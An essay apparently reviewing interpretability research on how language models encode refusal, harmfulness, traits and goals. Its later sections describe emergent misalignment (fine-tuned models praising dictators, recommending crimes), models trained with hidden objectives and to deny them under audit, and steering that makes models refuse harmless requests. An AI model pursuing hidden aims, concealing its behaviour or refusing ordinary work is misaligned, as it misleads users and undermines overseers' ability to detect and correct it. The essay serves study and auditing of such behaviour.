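Refusal is different because models refuse in similar words whatever the subject. Zhao and colleagues note that chat models usually learn fixed phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The first token of a reply is therefore nearly enough to tell whether the model is refusing. This is the main condition for a linear encoding in Jiang and colleagues' theorems.

We can also compare how the training target changes between helping and refusing for different subjects. Suppose a refusal always starts with the same token. If helpful replies also share a first token, the change is the same for every subject, so the cosine between the changes is 1. If helpful replies start with a different token for each subject, the cosine is 0.5. In the truth toy world, it was about −0.002. If the inputs contain an interaction as strong as the concept itself, Yang and colleagues'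 law gives final abstraction scores of 1, 0.27 and about 0 for these three cases.

| Property | Training signal | Predicted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful subject | Topics predict words in pretraining | Several topic directions, present before safety training |
| Judged harmfulness | Safety training, indirectly, and perhaps pretraining | Linearly readable, but with directions that may vary by kind of harm |
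| Refusal | A nearly uniform reply in safety training | A strongly shared direction near the start of the reply |

### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known evidence for a shared direction. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply. They kept the difference vector that influenced refusal most effectively. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

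One direction can therefore trigger refusal across many subjects, as the theory predicts. But the harmful instructions used to find that direction concerned harmful subjects, asked for something harmful and usually led to refusal, so these three properties varied together in the data.

The difference between two averages is also always a single vector, so this method could not have found several directions at once. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for refusal cones, which are sets of vectors of the form

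λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where v₁ to vₙ are perpendicular and every vector in the set influences refusal. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean that a model measures refusal in five ways. Suppose later layers measure it only along w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. The five coordinate axes are perpendicular, yet a step of length 1 along any of them raises the measurement by 0.45, and any nonzero combination with non-negative weights raises it too. This example explains why many directions could trigger refusal. The paper also tested whether refusal depends on each direction, and the example explains that dependence less well, because each axis accounts for only a fifth of w's squared length. Perpendicular directions can also interact in later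 layers. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, notes in its summary of this work that identifying distinct mechanisms requires accounting for nonlinear effects.

### Different reasons for refusing

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, and others requests that the model could not carry out or that were too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions, measured just before the reply, typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals clustered together, separately from those for refusals about missing abilities or information.

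The paper gives no baseline for these similarities. For most kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. If this average and the averages for two kinds of refusal are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two refusal directions are 60° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

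The effects of the directions are better evidence that refusals have something in common. Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations while models answered a set of prompts, half of which they normally refused. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. Those from incomplete requests produced short, confused replies, while those from requests that treated the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not human.

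Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, but their results include an exception. In Qwen-7B, adding the direction from incomplete requests left the refusal rate roughly unchanged, at about 50%. A sparse autoencoder analysis of Gemma and Llama models found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, and many other features specific to one or a few kinds.

This pattern broadly fits the argument from training targets. Two safety refusals tend to begin similarly, but a reply that asks for missing information is less similar to either.

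### Harmfulness before the decision

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at cases where the two differ. They studied the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Chat models place each request inside a fixed template, so a few standard tokens come between the user's last word and the reply. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

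These mismatched cases mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request. They grouped by refusal at the last token of the template, although in Llama-2 this happened only in later layers. The theory suggests that a refusal direction should appear at the template's last token, because the model produces the first word of its reply there.

These results are averages, and individual requests were less clearly separated. Zhao and colleagues also classified requests by their similarity to the harmful and harmless averages at the last request token. The table shows how often this method was correct on the mismatched cases.

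| Model | Harmful requests that the model accepted | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", so a classifier that only recognised such words should have done badly on them. However, the harmless requests used for comparison also included XSTest questions, and the classifier may have benefited from their common format.

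The harmfulness and refusal directions were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of new refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues took the two directions from different token positions, which could explain part of the difference. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity also varies by layer and is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

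Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by adding the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the request. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. When they pushed Qwen2's activations for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, its answers moved towards "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Both directions can make a model refuse an ordinary request, so refusals alone can't distinguish them, but their different effects on this question are good evidence that they have different roles.

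This result is weaker evidence that the harmfulness direction represents a judgement about the request. One example asks how to "kill the lights" in a room. If the direction represented only the topic of a request, the intervention could make the model treat this as a question about killing, and the model would also answer "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the directions varied between categories of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. The average for the refusal direction was 0.89. If they compared every category with the same harmless requests, as their method suggests, the triangle baseline of 0.5 applies here too. The harmfulness directions are then only slightly more similar than the baseline, while the refusal directions are far more similar.

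If each direction consists of a shared part and a perpendicular part specific to its category, with the same lengths in every category, the cosines imply that the shared part is 1.2 times as long as the specific part for harmfulness and 2.8 times as long for refusal. This is the clearest match with the prediction that safety training aligns the decision to refuse more strongly than it aligns harmfulness.

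### Probes that learn the wording

A probe for harmful requests can be very accurate without detecting harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models. The probes scored above 98% on new examples from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, so wording alone was enough to tell most of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

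On other datasets the probes did far worse. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, flagged only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because a probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would not flag a larger share of the harmless ones at any threshold. The probe may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions appears to consist of questions while Alpaca and AdvBench contain instructions. This explanation is an inference from the datasets, not a finding of the paper.

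Wang and colleagues tested how wording affected the probes by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which suggests that they responded to alarming words as well as to sentence structure.

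Despite these failures, the models could have a general representation of harmfulness that the probes did not learn. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. However, the researchers did not report this test on the reworded prompts, so the models could also have relied on alarming words. A stricter test would have models judge pairs of requests with similar wording and the same subject but different purposes.

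Training on more varied data seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of ordinary chats, harmful requests and attempts to manipulate models. They tested each probe on a collection left out of its training data. Without an added instruction, malicious directions transferred between sources with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. When they added an instruction to classify the message, Gemma's AUROC rose to 0.93.

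This resembles the theory's prediction that a shared two-way output will align directions across subjects, but the wording of the instruction complicates that explanation. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, mainly measured how well probes ranked messages from unseen collections. Asking for the label "A" or "B", without explaining either, improved the results about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign" (3.6 points versus 3.8 in Llama). Nothing in the instruction linked "A" to harm, so preparation to output a verdict on harmfulness can't fully explain the improvement. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

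### What was there before safety training

If the theory is right, base models should already have directions for harmful subjects, and safety training should create or greatly strengthen the shared refusal direction.

There is plenty of evidence that models carry information about harmful subjects in their early layers. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could separate malicious from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy after only a few layers. The paper attributes this to ethical concepts learned in pretraining. Given Wang and colleagues' results, the classifiers could instead have been responding to words in the prompts.

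Wang and colleagues compared base and chat models. They trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, another set of harmful prompts, and tested the probes on AdvBench.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

They describe the chat versions as slightly better, but in their table this is true only of Gemma. The similar scores suggest that the patterns these probes use come mostly from pretraining. That fits the prediction about subjects and wording, but it provides little evidence about judged harmfulness.

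The evidence on the refusal direction appears contradictory. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and compared it with activations in the corresponding base models. As in the chat models, the cosine similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) instead describes extracting a new refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same method as for its trained versions. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the trained versions, whereas the truth directions of all the versions were similar. A truth probe trained on the base model also worked about as well on the trained versions as their own probes did. This supports the distinction between truth, which pretraining seems to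 make linear, and refusal, which depends much more on later training.

However, the change in refusal was not complete. Adding the base direction to a version trained on example conversations raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. In the fully trained chat version, the base direction raised them only to 8%, while that version's own direction raised them to 100%. The base model also refused 21% of harmful requests without intervention, so pretraining had already taught it some refusal behaviour.

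Both papers' geometric findings can be correct. Suppose harmful prompts shift a base model's activations by 10 units along a direction for harmful subjects and by 1 unit along the chat model's refusal direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. The overall shift then has a cosine of only 0.1 with the refusal direction. But if activations in each group vary by only 0.25 units along the refusal direction, that direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts easily. Safety training could enlarge this small component and connect it to the reply.

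This example is invented, and neither paper reports the measurements needed to test it. Both papers used harmful requests about harmful subjects, so the feature that safety training strengthened could have represented either the subject or a judgement about the request.

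## Would it make a model's own goals linear?

For a language model, "goal" can mean several things. If a user asks for the cheapest train to Leeds, the prompt contains a stated goal. If the model is writing a story about a clerk who steers travellers to his cousin's hotel, the clerk has a character's goal. A standing goal would be an outcome, such as keeping users talking for as long as possible, that the model steers towards across many contexts, even when no prompt or character calls for it. Unlike a refusal, which settles one request, a standing goal would push many different decisions towards the same outcome. A probe for hidden aims would have to detect this kind of goal.

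### Goals that help predict text

The truth co-occurrence argument extends easily to stated goals and characters' goals, because both help a model predict later text. Suppose a character has one of four equally likely aims, and a different action suits each aim. In every scene, the character has a 70% chance of taking the action that suits their aim and a 10% chance of taking each of the others. Predicting each action without using the aim leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Using the aim reduces this by 0.64 bits, to 1.36.

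As with truth, this incentive doesn't directly favour a shared direction, because the same aim leads to different words in different scenes. A thief might pick a lock in one scene and flatter a guard in another.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of stated goals in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their prompts listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, for the model to carry out in order. They found 122 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) whose outputs could carry a task from a program in one language to a program in another, and added those outputs into one vector. The model could describe a task more than 90% of the time from this vector alone, taken three tokens before the task's code began. When the researchers added the vector while the model was completing a half-finished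 C++ program, the model carried out at least part of the task there in about 87% of cases.

If one vector has the same effect in two programming languages, the task behaves much as it would if it were linearly encoded. This inference needs care because Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the heads for their ability to transfer between languages. Their similarity scores also compare activations for single tasks, not the shifts between tasks.

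The model seems to keep rereading the task list as it writes, rather than carrying this vector forward. When the researchers made a broader set of 250 heads read the task list from a different prompt, the model switched to that prompt's next task about 94% of the time. The lasting record of a stated goal is therefore largely the prompt, and a standing goal would have no such text to reread.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids towards a goal square, and trained probes to identify the contents of each square. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time and a linear probe only 39.1%, from which they infer that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly.

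The design of the linear probe undermines this comparison. Its inputs were the activation h and the coordinates (x, y) of the square in question, so its score for "goal" had the form

w · h + ux + vy + c.

The difference between two squares' scores is then the same whatever h is, so the probe's ranking of the squares cannot change when the goal moves. The probe would fail even if two directions in h gave the goal's row and column exactly, because it cannot compare them with x and y. Training a linear probe to read the row and column from h would be a fairer test.

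### A goal that never varies

A small invented example shows why a standing goal is different. An agent sees a red box on one side and a blue box on the other. Let r be +1 if the red box is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let a be +1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left. If the correct move is always towards the red box, a network with one weight can compute

a = wr

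and solve the task with w = 1. With w = −1 it would head for the blue box. The goal is the sign of a weight, and the only activation, r, records where the red box is.

If the goal switches with the context, a cue g is +1 when the red box is the target and −1 when the blue box is. The correct move is then a = gr, another XOR, and the network has to represent g to compute it. As with the truth bit, knowing the target helps most when both targets are equally common, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the blue box becomes the target less often.

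More generally, knowing a variable G can't improve the prediction of the next token Y in context X by more than the entropy of G:

I(Y; G | X) ≤ H(G).

A constant goal has zero entropy, so training creates no pressure for a model to track it as a variable. A researcher couldn't train an ordinary probe for it either, because every example from that model would have the same goal.

A constant goal could still appear in the activations. The network could keep a coordinate that always equals 1 and multiply r by it without increasing the loss. A more realistic route is through pretraining. A language model is trained on text about people with many different goals, so it may already have something like g. Fine-tuning on examples that all lead to the red box, without a cue, could then fix g at +1. The model's goal would be constant but still explicitly represented, because the representation would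 be left over from training in which the goal varied.

The example also shows how goals differ from traits. An agent that always moves right has a trait, while an agent that seeks the red box moves towards it wherever it is. Changing the trait changes the output in the same way in every context, which favours a shared direction under Yang and colleagues' law. Changing the goal from blue to red has opposite effects on the output depending on where the red box is. This suggests that training should encourage linear encodings of traits more than of goals.

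### Why narrow training can change a model broadly

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics, may be the closest real case of fine-tuning that fixes such a variable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data explained that the same code was for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice.

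Models trained to give bad medical advice often become misaligned more broadly, though in principle they could learn to give the bad advice and change nothing else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change to the model, and a stable one keeps the loss low when something disturbs it.

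An invented example shows how efficiency could produce broad misalignment. Suppose a model already has a feature for bad advisers in general, with strength k, and one for bad medical advice, with strength 1. Let g and m be the new weights that fine-tuning puts on them. The harmfulness of an answer is kg + m on medical questions and kg on all others, and training requires kg + m = 1. Using only the general feature takes a weight change of size 1/k, and using only the medical one takes a change of size 1. Gradient descent starts from zero, moves along (k, 1) and stops at

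g = k/(k² + 1), m = 1/(k² + 1).

Harmfulness on unrelated questions is then k²/(k² + 1) of the trained level, which is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 3. This follows from the implicit bias of training towards small changes, because pretraining has left the features with different strengths.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None of the resulting models behaved meaningfully better on other topics at a similar or lower training loss.

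The bias also depends on how developers fine-tune. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and adds a small, restricted correction to each weight matrix. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt explain the general feature as a shortcut that lowers the loss when a method can make only limited changes, but becomes redundant when it can make more. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced plenty of broad misalignment.

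### A direction that several fine-tunes share

Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions Soligo and colleagues got from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Adding the direction could also raise misalignment, and removing it could lower it.

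A high cosine here may partly reflect the answers. Fine-tunes of the same model probably process harmful text similarly, so harmful answers could give them similar directions even if training had changed them in different ways. Nadaf avoided this by giving an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers while describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.0008 is the overlap expected by chance.

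Nadaf then removed these dimensions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that broad misalignment can be separated from that behaviour. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

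*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) traced the direction to particular attention heads in three fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in every fine-tune. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when the researchers replaced five heads' outputs with those of the original model.

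| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the selected heads clearly matter more than random ones.

These results fit the idea that fine-tuning sets an existing variable to a fixed value, though the variable seems to represent a trait rather than a goal. Nadaf's subspace separates reckless speakers from cautious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and that a single feature could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. None of these experiments includes a case where good advice would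 do more damage than bad advice. In such a case, an adviser whose goal was to harm users would give good advice, while a reckless one would still give bad advice.

### How far the direction reaches

Li and colleagues dispute that there is a general misalignment direction. They extended the comparison beyond advice datasets, using 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Cosine similarity |
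|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice in code format | 0.46 |

If we treat each fine-tune as a context, these cosines act as abstraction scores. They are high between datasets in a conversational format and low between conversation and code.

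The code direction may also contain a large component for style, since Zhang and colleagues note that models fine-tuned on insecure code give more code-like answers. To explain the cosine of 0.18, though, that component would have to be about five times as long as the part that the two directions share. Style also doesn't easily explain why removing the insecure-code direction from the medical fine-tune raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the fine-tune's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. Removing a direction unrelated to misalignment should have changed the rate very little.

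Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were farther from the training prompts. They measured the distance between each test prompt's activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

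Fading with distance is compatible with a single direction, however. The most restricted form of LoRA adds a matrix baᵀ to a weight matrix, which shifts the output for a prompt with activation h by

b(a · h).

The shift has the same direction b for every prompt, while its size depends on how closely h resembles a. If training makes a similar to the activations for the training prompts, the model will misbehave mainly on prompts like those. This also means that the method itself can guarantee a single direction within one fine-tune. What needs explaining is why separate fine-tunes arrive at similar directions. (This argument combines the algebra of LoRA with the paper's result, and does not come from the paper.)

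Li and colleagues also told the original models to act evil, using a system prompt. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was +0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning. A system prompt also applies equally to every question, whereas a persona that fine-tuning had tied to certain questions would weaken with distance.

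*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also makes a model worse at keeping different characters distinct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on emergent misalignment as a whole. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

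### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Other researchers have looked for directions that represent a model's character traits without first making the model misbehave. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, collects the model's activations when it does and doesn't show the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait.

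Chen and colleagues also found that adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from acquiring the trait, as Drake and Eberstadt describe. In the example with two features, the added vector supplies the harmfulness needed to fit the training data, so g and m don't need to grow. Conversely, when Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice, the rate of broadly misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

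Persona vectors represent traits. Like the refusal direction, they are computed by subtracting average activations, which can't show on its own that a trait has the same direction in every context. Successful steering on varied prompts is some evidence that it does.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for each role. In every model, these averages varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The roles' positions along this direction had correlations above 0.92 between models. The model's ordinary assistant character lay near one end, and pushing activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities.

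The main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 were nearly identical to those in the chat version, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the directions come from pretraining. But they obtained the base model's directions by running it on text that the chat version had written, and the shared text could account for some of the similarity.

The assistant axis represents a character that may have aims, such as being helpful, but the axis measures how much the model resembles its usual self, averaged over many questions. It is related to the misalignment subspace but distinct from it. Nadaf found an average cosine of 0.565 between the two, but removing only the part of the subspace outside the assistant direction still prevented misalignment.

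### Models with hidden objectives

Some researchers have trained objectives into models to test whether others can find them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a chat model's answers during training. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams of investigators identified the objective by several methods, including inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder.

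This is the closest that any of the evidence here comes to a standing goal. Each feature corresponds to a direction, so some information about the objective was linearly readable, but it may have been knowledge about the objective rather than whatever made the model pursue it. *AuditBench* (2026) trains models to have a range of hidden behaviours and reports that they often readily admitted the behaviour when asked, until further training taught them not to. A model that can describe its own behaviour represents that description, but the representation need not control the behaviour.

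*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to describe other models' activations. These oracles recovered hidden information, such as a secret word, better than the other interpretability methods tested. But a secret word is knowledge rather than a goal, and the result doesn't show that the information was linearly encoded, because an oracle can use nonlinear computation.

*The Model Organism Lottery* describes work in which researchers averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original, then amplified that difference, which was often enough to reveal the hidden behaviour. This bears on the constant-goal argument because it shows that an objective that never varies within a model can still appear as a constant shift between two models, as it would if fine-tuning had fixed g at +1.

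The shift might also be a by-product of narrow training. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the same hidden behaviour could be easy or hard to detect depending on how researchers trained it in. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

### Goals without a single representation

A model could pursue a goal without representing it in one place, or at all. In the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by copying in activations from a grid where the goal was elsewhere. This worked only when they changed every layer at once. Sen Sharma and colleagues found similar redundancy. Their model still completed most tasks after they blocked the 122 heads' access to the task list, and performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

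Neither result rules out a linear encoding. Many heads can add to the same direction, and Sen Sharma and colleagues used the sum of the heads' outputs to transfer tasks. A model that keeps rereading its prompt would also recover from a change to a single layer, which could explain why the smaller interventions in the grid had no effect.

Another grid experiment suggests how a tendency could exist only in the weights. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some grids, and the model still picked it up 17% of the time. 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Nothing in the prompt made the key a target, so this small tendency came from training. It might not need a variable for "wants keys", only weights that make the model more likely to move towards a key when there is one in the grid. The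 study did not look for such a variable.

Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence of this kind for misalignment. They found a direction that made a model misbehave when they added it during use, but steering towards it during training did not produce lasting broad misalignment. They conclude that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the weight changes rather than on movement along one direction.

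None of these studies directly tests whether a standing goal is linearly encoded. A direct test could train several copies of one base model to pursue different outcomes, without mentioning those outcomes in any prompt. The test situations would have to make each goal require opposite actions at different times, as the position of the red box does, so that a trait couldn't be mistaken for a goal. Researchers could then check whether the shift in activations between two copies has the same direction in every situation. They would also need to add that shift to one copy and see whether that copy starts to choose whatever serves the other's goal, including in situations absent from both copies' training.
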